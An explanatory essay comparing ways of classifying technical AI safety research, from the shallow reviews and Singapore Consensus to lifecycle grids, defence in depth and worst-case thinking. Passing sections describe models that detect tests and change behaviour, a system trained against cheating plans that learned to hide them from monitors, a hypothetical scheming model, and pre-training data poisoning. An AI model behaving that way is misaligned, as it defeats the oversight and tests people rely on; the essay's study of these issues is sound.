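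Basic science is hard to fit into a matrix. The 2025 review includes research on topics such as glitch tokens, fragments of text that make language models behave strangely, because it may help people develop a theory of how models work. It is too early to name the threat such a theory would block. Shah and colleagues similarly describe agent foundations (the mathematical study of agency) and the science of deep learning as worth funding, but leave both out of their strategy, which is built around methods that developers could apply soon.

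A scheme based on threats also can't include a threat that nobody has thought of. Shah and colleagues deliberately put off some dangers, including AI systems that edit their own weights and the unknown abilities of a superintelligence. They assume capabilities will grow smoothly enough, relative to the computing power and research put into them, for people to see new dangers coming. Their approach to misuse also assumes that dangerous capabilities will appear in models that a few developers control. If such capabilities came from combining several easily copied components, an attacker could rebuild any component that had safeguards without them.

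## Sorting by technique

A scheme based on technique groups research by method, regardless of the danger it is meant to address. Two researchers who train small classifiers on a model's internal activity belong in the same category, even if one hopes to catch fraudsters and the other hopes to catch an AI system that hides its plans. Research with no known payoff yet, such as the study of glitch tokens, is easy to classify this way because it already has a method.

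The shallow reviews are the most useful case to study, since the same project has sorted roughly the same field three times.

### Three editions of the shallow review

| Edition | Top-level headings | Links |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Understand existing models; Control the thing; Make AI solve it; Theory | About 200 |
| 2024 | The same four, plus Safety by design and Miscellaneous | About 300 |
| 2025 | Black-box safety; White-box safety; Safety by construction; Make AI solve it; Theory; Multi-agent first; Evals; and a list of companies, "Labs" | About 800 |

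Gavin's 2023 edition used "control" broadly to mean finding out how to affect a model's behaviour predictably. "Make AI solve it" covered using AI systems to supervise other AI systems or to do safety research. The 2024 edition added a residual category and a heading for attempts to avoid deep learning altogether. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says that "quite a lot of the juiciest work" ended up in the residual category, and takes this as a sign that something was wrong with its categories, or with using a tree at all.

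The switch in 2025 from control and understanding to black-box and white-box work changed how research was sorted. The old headings sorted it by purpose, according to whether researchers wanted to change a model or find out what it does. The new headings sort it by whether researchers use the model's internals, which is closer to sorting by technique.

The change reduced activation engineering from two entries to one. Researchers using this method alter the numbers passing through a running network to steer its output, so they both learn about the model and control it. Gavin therefore listed the method twice in 2023, with about 15 full-time workers under understanding and about 20 under control. The two entries shared several people and papers, so adding them up would have counted some people twice. The 2025 edition lists the method only under white-box safety.

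The other 2025 headings are based on different criteria. "Multi-agent first" is based on what researchers study, and "Labs" on who employs them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives evals a heading because the category had become "so massive", although most evals are black-box work. "Make AI solve it" also overlaps with the new split. The black-box part of the review has an entry called "Black-box make-AI-solve-it", where 5 of the 12 papers are about debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate also has an entry under the main "Make AI solve it" heading.

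### Did the field change, or the authors' view of it?

The number of links quadrupled from 200 in 2023 to 800 in 2025, but this is a poor measure of how fast the field grew. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates growth at about 20% a year. At that rate, there would have been 288 links in 2025, so more than 500 of the 800 must have another explanation.

Most of the difference probably comes from a better search, though the 2025 team also credits growth in the field: "We looked harder and the field has grown." In 2023, Gavin included agendas that came to mind and had at least one person recently working on them, and did not seek out academics who don't describe their work as alignment. For the 2025 edition, the team collected more than 3,000 candidate links, searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and went through all the papers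 by about 120 safety researchers. They also spent about two hours on each entry, up from one the year before.

Changes to the categories are easier to interpret when the same paper appears in two editions. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, for example, trains a model to reason about a written set of rules before answering. The 2024 edition lists this work under "iterative alignment", a broad category for improving a model by optimising its outputs. The 2025 edition lists it under a new section on model specifications and constitutions. The new section therefore includes work that was previously listed elsewhere, though companies may well also have been doing more work of this kind by 2025.

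Emergent misalignment is a clearer case of change in the field, since it was too new for the earlier editions to include.

The approach now called Guaranteed-Safe AI, in which AI systems must prove that their outputs meet a safety requirement, appeared in 2023 as two neighbouring entries under "Theory". Gavin hoped that the two projects would merge. By 2024 it was a single "multi-team agenda" under "Control the thing", and in 2025 it moved to "Safety by construction". The merger reflects how researchers had come to describe their work. The basic idea of checking outputs against a formal specification hadn't changed, so the moves between headings mostly reflect how the reviewers saw it.

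The team chose some of the new names as a matter of policy, and describes its 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". For instance, an entry named after the research organisation Timaeus became "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability". The 2024 edition had already renamed "prosaic alignment" as "iterative alignment", because the reviewers thought a category should have a name its members would accept.

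These revisions make it risky to compare staff estimates from year to year. The estimate for iterative alignment went from more than 1,000 full-time workers in 2024 to more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025, but it is unlikely that half the workforce left. Both figures are lower bounds, so they don't contradict each other, and by 2025 the review had separate entries for related work such as synthetic training data.

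Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety warns that the 2025 taxonomy is specific to that year. The team began with the previous year's list, their own expertise and the first papers they collected, then split and merged agendas as they went. (They also tried having an AI system update the taxonomy from the papers, with poor results.)

### What holds an agenda together

The reviews classify agendas. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives three possible grounds for calling something an agenda: "Similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators." The 2025 edition has examples of all three. "Sparse coding" is a method of breaking a network's internal activity into simpler parts that people may be able to interpret. "Lie and deception detectors" is an aim that researchers pursue by several methods. "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach" is largely the work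 of one company, AE Studio, and the review describes it as "agenda-agnostic".

The scheme sorts by technique at the top but often by something else lower down. Two papers on unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a trained model) appear under sparse coding because they use that method, and they are missing from the 18 outputs listed under unlearning. Someone who wanted to know how much work there was on unlearning would have to look in both places.

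The reviewers acknowledge that people and papers can appear at several points in the tree, "so it's not a dumb partition". One OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, appears in four places. It is listed under OpenAI, under emergent misalignment and character training (both in black-box safety), and under model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model (in white-box safety). The reviewers also say their white-box section "isn't very conceptually clean". They point readers to tidier frameworks for interpretability but judge them "not useful for descriptive purposes". That is a reasonable defence of a scheme meant to record what people are doing, but the overlap makes the sizes of the categories hard to interpret.

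### Testing the black-box and white-box line

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes training in its black-box part because developers are guided by the model's outputs and don't need to understand what happens inside. White-box researchers examine or alter particular parts of the internals. "Black-box" therefore doesn't mean that researchers lack access to the model, since training changes the weights and is impossible without them.

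**Unlearning.** The review puts this under black-box safety, while noting that it is a mixture of the two approaches. It then divides the 18 outputs:

| Kind of work | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Mostly black-box | 5 |
| Mostly white-box | 8 |
| Changes to pre-training | 4 |
| Frameworks | 1 |

This supposedly black-box agenda contains more white-box than black-box work. Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants also uses "white-box" to describe the test instead of the method. To qualify for funding, researchers must test whether an attacker who has the model's weights, but not the deleted information, can recover that information. A method could therefore pass without examining the model's internals, or fail despite carefully editing them.

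**Reading a model's written reasoning.** Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or another AI system can check it for signs of misbehaviour. The review classes this as black-box because the monitor reads text "rather than studying the actual internal states". Yet it also justifies the monitoring on the grounds that the text is a legible signal of the model's internal state. How much the monitor learns about that state depends on how faithfully the text reflects the computation that produced the answer, and several of the papers listed in the review find that it often doesn't. The black-box label fits the method, which doesn't require examining the network's internals, but it separates this work from interpretability research with nearly the same purpose.

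The review lists lie detectors under white-box safety, although it defines them as "white- or black-box detectors". A white-box detector might be a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. A black-box detector uses only what the model writes. The earlier editions avoided the problem by grouping such work by purpose. Their control category included indirect deception monitoring, which covered both tricking a model into reporting on itself and "the equivalent of brain scans".

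In each of these cases, the distinction works fairly well for a single experiment, because one can check whether the researchers used the model's internals, but it works badly for agendas, because many are defined by a shared aim that people pursue both with and without using internals. Labelling each paper would be more accurate than labelling each agenda, and the review's entry on unlearning already does this.

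The review's decision to list steering under black-box safety is harder to justify. It defines steering as manipulating "internal representations/token probabilities" while the model runs, without changing the weights. Changing token probabilities could count as black-box work, but changing internal representations is activation engineering, which the review lists under white-box safety. The steering entry also includes *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, which seems to break the rule against changing weights.

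### A university list and a funder's list

Two other overviews from 2025 divide the field partly by technique. The Berkeley postdoctoral researcher's *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* has eight headings:

1. Alignment
2. Security
3. Robustness & Reliability
4. Interpretability & Transparency
5. Formal Methods & Structured Reasoning
6. Evaluation & Deployment
7. Model Governance
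8. Socio-Technical Factors

The Berkeley taxonomy does not sort research by threat model or lifecycle stage. It also does not separate theory from experiment, because many of its topics involve both. As a result, it puts agent foundations, the mathematical study of agency, beside program synthesis and formal verification, whose practitioners use some of the same mathematical tools, rather than under "Theory" as the shallow reviews do.

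But sorting by "research area" doesn't follow a single principle of division, and it partly brings back the principles that the author set aside. "Security" mostly concerns adversaries, a kind of threat. "Evaluation & Deployment" includes both the arguments for approving a model before release and the monitoring afterwards, which belong to different stages. Only some headings, such as formal methods, name techniques.

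The taxonomy also reflects where its author works. It includes privacy, watermarking and user interfaces, which fit more easily into a university department's research than into the narrower idea of safety used in the shallow review. The author told a commenter who had made a similar taxonomy that the commenter's focused on work at AI companies, while the Berkeley one was "somewhat biased towards academia".

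Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) groups its 21 research areas into "five rough clusters": adversarial machine learning (five areas), sophisticated misbehaviour in language models (five), model transparency (seven), trust from first principles (two), and alternative approaches (two). The first cluster is defined by an exercise in which one team tries to make an AI system follow a safety rule reliably and another looks for cases where it breaks the rule. The transparency cluster is also based on method, but the misbehaviour cluster is based on a kind of failure, and the last cluster holds whatever doesn't fit in the others.

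Open Philanthropy acknowledges that the areas overlap. Robust unlearning, for example, is an area in the adversarial cluster and also a suggested use of interpretability in the transparency cluster. Open Philanthropy also says that the list favours subjects its grant evaluators know.

The three overviews disagree about several techniques:

| Work | Shallow review, 2025 | Berkeley taxonomy | Open Philanthropy |
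|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Black-box safety | Interpretability & Transparency | Adversarial machine learning |
| Written reasoning | Black-box safety | Evaluation & Deployment | Split between misbehaviour and transparency |
| Debate | Make AI solve it, and black-box safety | Alignment | Adversarial machine learning |
| Probes of internal activity | White-box safety | Interpretability & Transparency | Model transparency |

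Probes are the only technique in the table that the schemes classify consistently, probably because a probe is a tool and the other three are closer to projects. People can agree on what a tool does even if they disagree about its purpose. Unlearning reasonably fits more than one category. The Berkeley taxonomy groups it with model editing because both change what a model knows, while Open Philanthropy focuses on whether it withstands attack.

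Brown and Young's maze experiments fit fairly clearly under the shallow review's entry on the safety of reinforcement learning. The work is black-box because they watched what the agents did, and the entry explicitly covers goal misgeneralisation. If they had looked for the agents' preferences inside the networks, the study could also have gone under white-box safety. The review lists one paper on planning in reinforcement learning in both places.

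### Finding people, and missing problems

Sorting by technique is most useful for finding skills and the people who have them. Most entries in the 2025 shallow review name some researchers, and many estimate how many work full-time on the agenda. A student who knows how to train probes can see who else does it, what they have published and what critics say about it. One reader of the Berkeley taxonomy turned it into a spreadsheet with columns for the skills each topic builds, the academic labs working on it and the best conferences. Relevant skills, labs and conferences are much easier to identify for a technique than for a threat, because people who share a method tend to read the same papers and go to the same meetings.

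Open Philanthropy relies only partly on this advantage. Its request describes the dangers in a separate part, which covers AI agents of roughly human ability and methods that might still work on superintelligent systems. Researchers with defined interests should start with the list of areas, while newcomers and people open to several areas should read about the dangers first. Applicants may also have to explain how their proposal connects to those dangers, which matters because a skilled researcher can do excellent work with a method that has little to do with the dangers.

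A problem that nobody knows how to approach has no technique, and so no obvious category. The shallow review makes this worse by moving agendas without public output that year to the bottom of the page. It partly compensates by tagging each agenda with the problems it might help solve, its general approach and its degree of pessimism. But only agendas get tags, so a problem with no agenda has no entry of its own in the main tree. Open Philanthropy does invite "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, in case no existing approach is enough. That area is in the leftover cluster and is one of only three marked with a dagger.

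Methods can also be hard to track when their names change. Gavin complained in 2023 that the field had no common knowledge of which ideas people had abandoned or renamed. The 2023 edition had an entry for "externalised reasoning oversight" at Anthropic, which involved training models to print their actual reasoning and then checking it. Much of that idea appears in the 2025 edition as "chain of thought monitoring", under a different top-level heading and with a longer list of organisations. Someone who searched only for the old name could easily conclude that the work had stopped.

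In 2023 and 2024 the reviews called research on odd behaviour in language models "eliciting model anomalies" and said that it wasn't an agenda. In 2025 they listed it as an agenda called "model psychopathology", with an estimated 5 to 20 full-time workers. The two descriptions are clearly continuous, since both mention the reversal curse, a language model's tendency to learn that A is B without learning that B is A. But a table of agendas by year would show a new field appearing in 2025.

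The reviews have one safeguard against this, a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive. It lets readers distinguish work that has ended from work that the reviewers have merely moved, provided someone notices that the work has ended. An agenda owned by one organisation is easy to check, and the reviewers asked the people involved in most of those without new output. Very large agendas with no leader are harder to check because there is nobody to ask.

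## Sorting by lifecycle stage and layer of intervention

A classifier that recognises instructions for making bioweapons can filter them out of a model's training data or block questions about them in a finished chatbot. Sorting by technique puts both uses in one category, even though different people do the work at different times, and someone who downloads the model can switch off only the second filter. A lifecycle scheme separates the two uses because it sorts interventions by when they act, from data collection to the aftermath of an incident.

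Many lifecycle schemes also classify interventions, often implicitly, by whether they act on the model's weights, the software around the model, the organisation that runs it, or the wider society. The grid below separates lifecycle stage from layer of intervention and gives one example in each cell.

| When it acts | On the model | On the surrounding software | On the organisation | On society |
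|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Remove weapons protocols from training text | Scan data sources for tampering | Set rules on what staff may collect | Share filters among developers |
| Training | Train on hostile inputs | Seal off the training environment | Require approval before scaling up | Track who uses large amounts of computing power |
| Testing | Look inside the network for deception | Attack an agent together with its tools | Let in outside auditors | Run trials of effects on users' mental health |
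| Deployment | Edit the weights to correct an error | Filter the chatbot's answers | Release in stages | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| After an incident | Make the model unlearn a dangerous skill | Isolate the compromised parts | Alert senior managers | Pool incident reports across companies |

The grid has a clear place for some failures that fit awkwardly into the triad of specification, robustness and assurance. For example, Uber's managers rarely reviewed what their test-car operators were doing, which was a failure at the organisational layer during deployment.

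### Three areas in 2025

In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical research on general-purpose AI. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) divides this research into three areas. Risk assessment covers measuring how severe and likely harms are. Development covers specifying, building and verifying a system, and control covers monitoring the system and intervening once it exists.

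Only the division between development and control is based on time. People assess risk at every stage, and the tools they use support both development and control.

Even the line between development and control depends on what counts as the system. The *Singapore Consensus* illustrates this with an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. The filter is a control added afterwards if the system is the language model alone, but building it is part of development if the system includes the filter. (The caption for this example names development and risk assessment as the two options, apparently by mistake, because the sentence before it is about development and control.) Its glossary counts content filters as components of an AI system, which would put them under development, but the main text discusses filtering a chatbot's responses under control.

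### A fourth area in 2026

A second meeting, in May 2026, led to a new edition that July, which made *societal resilience* a fourth area. The term means society's ability to prepare for and recover from AI failures and misuse. The stated reason for the change is that growing incidents of misuse and malfunction had shown that preventing harm was not enough. The edition cites increases in AI-assisted cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. It also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

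In the 2025 edition, resilience was the last topic under control and took up one paragraph of five sentences. In 2026 it had six pages, compared with four for what was left of control. Much of the material came from elsewhere:

| Topic | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing society for disruption | Control | Societal resilience |
| Responding to incidents | Control | Societal resilience |
| Identifying AI-generated content | Control | Societal resilience |
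| Spotting malicious users | Control | Societal resilience |
| Verifying the identity of AI agents | Control | Societal resilience |
| Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful | Development | Control |
| Corrigibility and agent foundations | Control | No entry |
| Companies' internal use of their own models | No entry | Societal resilience |
| Markets and institutions suited to AI agents | A passing mention under control | Societal resilience |

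Work on identifying AI-generated content, for instance by adding a hidden watermark, shows the effect of the new heading. Both editions describe these methods as imperfect but useful, like fingerprinting in forensic science. The research barely changed between editions, though the later one adds that the largest obstacle is getting products to adopt it. But the 2025 edition listed this work among many topics in monitoring, while the 2026 edition placed it in an area singled out as increasingly important. A funder relying only on the headings would reasonably have given it more attention in the second year.

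Besides changing the presentation, the new heading gave space to subjects that had little or none before, such as reputation systems for AI agents and teaching the public to recognise AI propaganda. The rise in incidents was also a reason to reconsider priorities. Neither edition shows whether funders changed their spending as a result.

The fourth area, societal resilience, also changed the basis for sorting. Development and control differ in when they act, but resilience differs from control mainly in what it acts on. A tool that acts on several layers can therefore go in two places. In its discussion of control, the 2026 edition describes hardware that can report what is running on it. It brings up the same hardware again under resilience, as a way to verify international agreements.

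### The same research by policy area

The 2026 edition has a second index, meant for policymakers, that sorts the same research into seven areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. Each entry explains what is at stake and lists research directions with references to the main text. The entry on biological and chemical security, for example, lists studies of how much a model helps would-be attackers, filters for training data, unlearning that is hard to reverse, and screening of DNA orders.

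Counting these references gives an idea of how much the headings matter. The counts exclude a closing list of directions that apply to every policy area.

| Research area | Policy areas that refer to it, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 |
| Development | 6 |
| Control | 2 |
| Societal resilience | 7 |

Control's score fell from 7 to 2 because the headings changed. The lower score makes control look relevant only to AI agents and loss of control. Under the 2025 headings, control would still have included incident response and monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, and all seven policy areas would have referred to it.

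The policy index also contains information that is hard to show in a list of stages. According to the index, the science on child safety is comparatively mature, and progress depends mostly on standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. A reader who saw only "training data" and "content labelling" among the research topics might conclude that new methods were the main need.

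### Making a system and checking it

The survey *AI Alignment* divides its subject into *forward alignment* and *backward alignment*. Forward alignment means training a system to meet a set of requirements. It consists of learning from feedback and learning under changed conditions, which correspond roughly to outer and inner alignment. Backward alignment, which consists of assurance and governance, means checking whether the system meets the requirements in practice, setting rules for its development and use, and revising the requirements based on what people learn. The two form a cycle because the revised requirements guide the next round of training.

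Despite its name, backward alignment takes place before, during and after training, and after release, according to the survey. The two halves differ in whether they make a system or check it, but one technique can do both. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, is part of assurance when it produces evidence about a model, and part of training when developers use the successful attacks as new examples.

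Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, follow the order of events more closely. They sort more than 900 papers on language models by stage: data preparation, pre-training (the first and largest round of training), post-training, deployment and commercial use. Of the 25 earlier surveys they compare with their own, 19 covered deployment, but only 7 covered data and 6 covered pre-training. They made the comparison to show the need for their survey, so the sample isn't neutral. It is still a good example of how sorting by stage can reveal gaps, because a survey organised by kind of attack could omit pre-training without anyone noticing.

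A problem can begin at one stage of a model's lifecycle and appear at another. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) sets out a lifecycle for these models and notes that a single issue may have causes at several stages. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which corrupting as little as 0.1% of the pre-training data affected a model's behaviour even after extensive fine-tuning. The harm appears in use, but a remedy might be applied to the data, during use, or at a stage in between. A paper on such a remedy could be classified by where the problem begins or where the remedy is applied.

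Some categories in the full-lifecycle survey also don't correspond to distinct stages. Wang and colleagues put AI agents under deployment because they treat an agent as a model with tools and memory added. Adding these changes the layer, not the stage, and developers can train a model to use tools long before they release it. Model editing and unlearning get a chapter between post-training and deployment, although they are partly meant for updating models already in use. Editing and unlearning overlap considerably, and Wang and colleagues separate them to make the survey easier to read.

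### A count of 831 safeguards

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) classified recommendations instead of research papers. They extracted 831 *mitigations*, actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful, from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. They tried sorting these by stage of risk management, by stage of the AI lifecycle, by who acts, by the risk addressed, and by whether the target was a model or human behaviour. Combining lifecycle stage with the division between technical and human measures accommodated the most items. After three rounds of revision, they had 4 categories and 23 subcategories.

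| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125) |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Safety engineering for models (38) |
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Unclassified | 16 (2%) | |

These categories make it fairly clear who has to act. A company's board handles conflicts of interest, its security staff protect the model's weights, and outside researchers need access to the system. The categories also show which measures are rarely mentioned. Protections against conflicts of interest appear in only 3 of the 13 documents, and whistleblower protections account for 10 of the 831 items.

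"Model alignment", the subject of most of the research in the shallow reviews, accounts for only 9. This count is weak evidence of how much alignment research there is, because the 13 documents mainly contain advice for organisations. One recommendation to align a model may correspond to hundreds of papers, whereas a testing procedure may take up a dozen recommendations. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency doesn't show importance or rate of adoption.

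The unclassified items include "avoiding hype" and "safety culture". A good safety culture is hard to fit into a scheme made of actions because it affects every stage and can't easily be reduced to a particular action. The investigators of the Uber crash nevertheless blamed an inadequate safety culture.

### Work with no clear stage

Interpretability doesn't belong to any one stage. The *Singapore Consensus* puts it under verification, as part of development, but also lists a model's "internal cognition" among the things operators can monitor after release. *AI Alignment* treats interpretability as a kind of assurance, a possible source of feedback in training, and one of the four properties an aligned system should have. Particular uses are easy to place, but the research behind them may not be. A probe that looks for deception belongs to testing when auditors run it before release and to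 deployment when it monitors a chatbot in use, while the paper that introduces the probe belongs to neither stage. Brown and Young's maze study is also hard to place, because they tested finished agents to learn about the effects of training.

*Continual learning*, in which a model keeps changing its weights while people use it, removes the boundary between training and deployment. Wang and colleagues' deployment chapter covers safety after the model's parameters have become fixed. A model that learns from its users never reaches that point, and it may behave differently after passing its tests. The cycle in *AI Alignment* works better here because it includes repeated checking. Sorting by layer also works well, because a change to the weights belongs to the same layer whenever it happens.

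When companies use models internally before releasing them, it is unclear when deployment begins. According to the 2026 edition, developers first use their most capable models inside the company, without external oversight, and rely on them to build new models and automate safety checks. If deployment means public release, tests run just before it come too late to prevent harm from this internal use. Defining deployment as the first use with real consequences would solve most of the problem. The 2026 edition puts research on internal use under societal resilience, because that research concerns how outside authorities could learn what companies are doing. This placement is sensible for someone designing a reporting system, but an engineer who wants to protect a company from its own unreleased model would probably look elsewhere.

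Theoretical work often doesn't belong to any lifecycle stage. *AI Alignment* discusses mathematical work on power-seeking and shutdown in its introduction, outside the four parts of its cycle. In 2025, the contributors in Singapore put corrigibility and agent foundations under control, which they defined as acting after a system exists, although much of this theory is about how to design an agent. By 2026 that entry was gone, and off-switches had moved to a companion report on AI agents, which arranges ten principles under three stages and includes "interruptibility" in the last, operation and monitoring. The mathematics of why an agent might resist being switched off is harder to fit into such a list. The Berkeley taxonomy, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, avoids the problem with a heading for formal methods, under which it includes theory without specifying when anyone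 would use it.

### Defence in depth

Both Singapore documents justify their structure by *defence in depth*, the layered protection that Hendrycks and colleagues described with the Swiss cheese model. The layers are alternatives, since stopping an attack once is enough. An empty category therefore leaves one fewer chance to prevent harm, but strengthening another layer might make up for it. By contrast, the plan that Turner criticised requires developers to solve both outer and inner alignment.

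Safeguards may share only some of their weaknesses, a case between full independence and complete overlap. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the events that each of three safeguards misses an attack, then the chance that all three miss it is:

P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂)

The second term is the chance that the second safeguard fails *given that the first has failed*. Multiplying the three ordinary failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that when one safeguard fails, the others don't become more likely to fail.

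If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1³ = 0.1% of attacks get past all three. Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness all three share, and that each safeguard independently misses about 5.26% of the rest. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attacks overall, but 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³, or about 5.01%, get past all three, which is about 50 times as many.

| Safeguards | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through with the shared weakness |
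|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| Three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | 0.01% | 5.00% |
| Three, plus an unrelated one that misses half of all attacks | 0.05% | 2.51% |

When safeguards share a weakness, adding a mediocre one without that weakness helps far more than adding another good one with it. Testing each of the original safeguards separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would fail 10% of the time whether or not they shared a weakness. Sorting them by stage and layer wouldn't reveal it either, because safeguards at different stages and layers can share a weakness.

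The two editions describe several ways this could happen. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily disable its external filters, and the developer can no longer monitor who uses it, so two safeguards disappear at once. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which weakens the tests and every later decision that relies on them, such as a company's approval of a wider release. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, but nobody has verified that the supervisors are aligned.

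One safeguard can also weaken another. The 2025 edition describes a system that openly planned to cheat on programming tasks. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them instead. The training made monitoring less reliable, but a scheme that lists training and monitoring separately would count them as two layers of protection.

None of these schemes records how safeguards affect one another. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy doesn't assess interactions, effectiveness or cost. However, both editions of the Singapore document recommend research on combining several control strategies and estimating the probability that they succeed together. Researchers can't estimate this from each safeguard's failure rate alone, so they would need to attack the whole set at once and record which safeguards fail together.

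Independence is also a stronger argument for societal resilience than the rise in incidents, which might only call for better filters and training. A company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous one whether the customer got the design from a jailbroken chatbot, a stolen model or a textbook. Some measures in the same category lack this advantage. If defenders use a language model to find and repair software faults, and attackers use a similar model to look for them, both may overlook the same faults. But the defenders may also accept a flawed repair that another kind of check would have caught.

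## Prosaic or foundational, average case or worst case

Some schemes sort research by the kind of AI system researchers expect. These expectations matter because two researchers can agree that a safeguard acts on a model during training but disagree about whether it is worth building. One scheme separates *prosaic* from *foundational* work according to whether advanced AI will resemble present machine learning closely enough for research on present systems to carry over. Another separates *average-case* from *worst-case* work by what a method has to withstand. A lot of research doesn't fit on a single scale from optimistic engineers to pessimistic theorists, although people often treat the two distinctions that way.

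### Prosaic and foundational work

In 2016, Paul Christiano called artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do roughly whatever people can) "prosaic" if developers build it without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They might, for example, train larger neural networks with familiar methods such as reinforcement learning. *Prosaic alignment* is the problem of getting such a system to do what people want. Christiano wasn't sure that AGI would be prosaic, but he thought the possibility deserved priority because prosaic AGI might arrive soon, and because researchers already knew roughly what the system would be made of and could start on the problem at once.

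This definition applies to the AI system, not the safety method. Christiano thought nobody yet knew how to align a prosaic AGI, so a researcher who works on prosaic alignment may well expect current safety methods to fail.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued for foundational work. *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* describes most of their research as "deconfusion", which roughly means understanding an idea such as agency clearly enough to ask sensible questions about it. They sometimes compared alignment with chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited speed could play perfectly by searching every line of play, and practical programs approximated that search. MIRI's researchers argued that alignment lacked even this starting point, because nobody could write down a safe and useful AI program for a computer with unlimited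 speed.

*Agent foundations*, the usual category for this work, covers the philosophy and mathematics of agency, optimisation, decisions and concepts. A typical problem is how an agent could modify itself and be confident that its goals would stay the same.

Foundational research especially appeals to people who expect advanced AI not to be a neural network, but the chess argument applies to neural networks too. It will be hard to train a network to be a safe agent if nobody can say what a safe agent is. Someone can therefore expect AGI to be prosaic and still favour foundational research.

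### Average and worst over what?

Research with an average-case aim seeks methods that typically work well, and research with a worst-case aim seeks methods that work even when everything goes as badly as it could. A pessimistic-case aim lies between the two. These definitions are incomplete until someone specifies what varies. Brown and Young, for example, tested 108 trained agents in 276 mazes, where one could look for the worst maze, the worst agent, or both.

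Suppose a training method produces an honest but clumsy model nine times in ten and a scheming model one time in ten. Ordinary requests make up 99.9% of use, and in the other 0.1% a model could do harm unnoticed. The honest model does harm by accident in 1% of ordinary requests and 2% of the rare ones. The scheming model does no harm in ordinary requests but deliberately does harm in all of the rare ones.

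| Chance of harm | Average over situations | Worst situation |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the models that training might produce | 0.91% | 11.8% |
| Worst model that training might produce | 1.0% | 100% |

If h(m, x) is the chance that model m does harm in situation x, the top-left figure is the mean of h over both m and x, and the bottom-right figure is its maximum over both. The bottom-left figure comes from the honest model, because the schemer does harm only 0.1% of the time when averaged over situations. A developer who compared the two models on average behaviour would therefore choose the schemer.

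### Reasons for assuming the worst

Christiano has described a research method that looks for the worst model that training might produce. He proposes an algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it leads to a model that deliberately works against people. The story doesn't have to be likely. If he finds one, he changes the algorithm and tries again. He hopes this can work partly because of an intuition that software that searches for ways to kill its makers must contain an avoidable mistake.

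His 2021 work with colleagues on *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to reveal what it knows, gives an example. An AI system guards a diamond, and developers train it to answer questions about whether the diamond is safe. It might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. If people supplied all the training answers, a model that learned either one would get a perfect score. Their answers would differ only when a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

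The guard in this story is an ordinary trained network, so Christiano combined a prosaic assumption about AI with a worst-case aim.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2021 that people have several reasons for worst-case thinking and tend to confuse them. An adversary may be searching for a system's weak point, which makes an unlikely flaw a likely cause of failure. A single failure may be unacceptable, however rare. Researchers may have no idea how likely the bad outcomes are. Or they may find the worst case easier to reason about, since one counterexample is enough to reject a proposal.

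These reasons support different conclusions. Someone who assumes, to simplify the analysis, that a model is scheming has given no evidence that models scheme. Evidence that most models don't scheme may be a reason not to spend most of a budget on the scheming case, but it doesn't count against using the assumption to test a proposed algorithm.

### Ngo's grid

*Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) classifies research by both target case and type of approach. Ngo wanted a definition that didn't depend on predicting a project's effects, because the same work often makes AI both safer and more capable. For instance, reinforcement learning from human feedback makes language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks.

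The grid has three kinds of approach. Engineering mainly tries to make things work. Behaviourist science studies how training affects what a model does, and cognitivist science studies what happens inside the model. Ngo takes the last two names from psychology, where researchers who described only behaviour eventually had to accept the study of mental states.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
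|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | Learning from human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo says worst-case misbehaviour may be very rare and happen mainly when a model predicts that nobody will notice. He compares preventing it to computer security, which takes different skills from ordinary programming and tends not to get done unless a team prioritises it.

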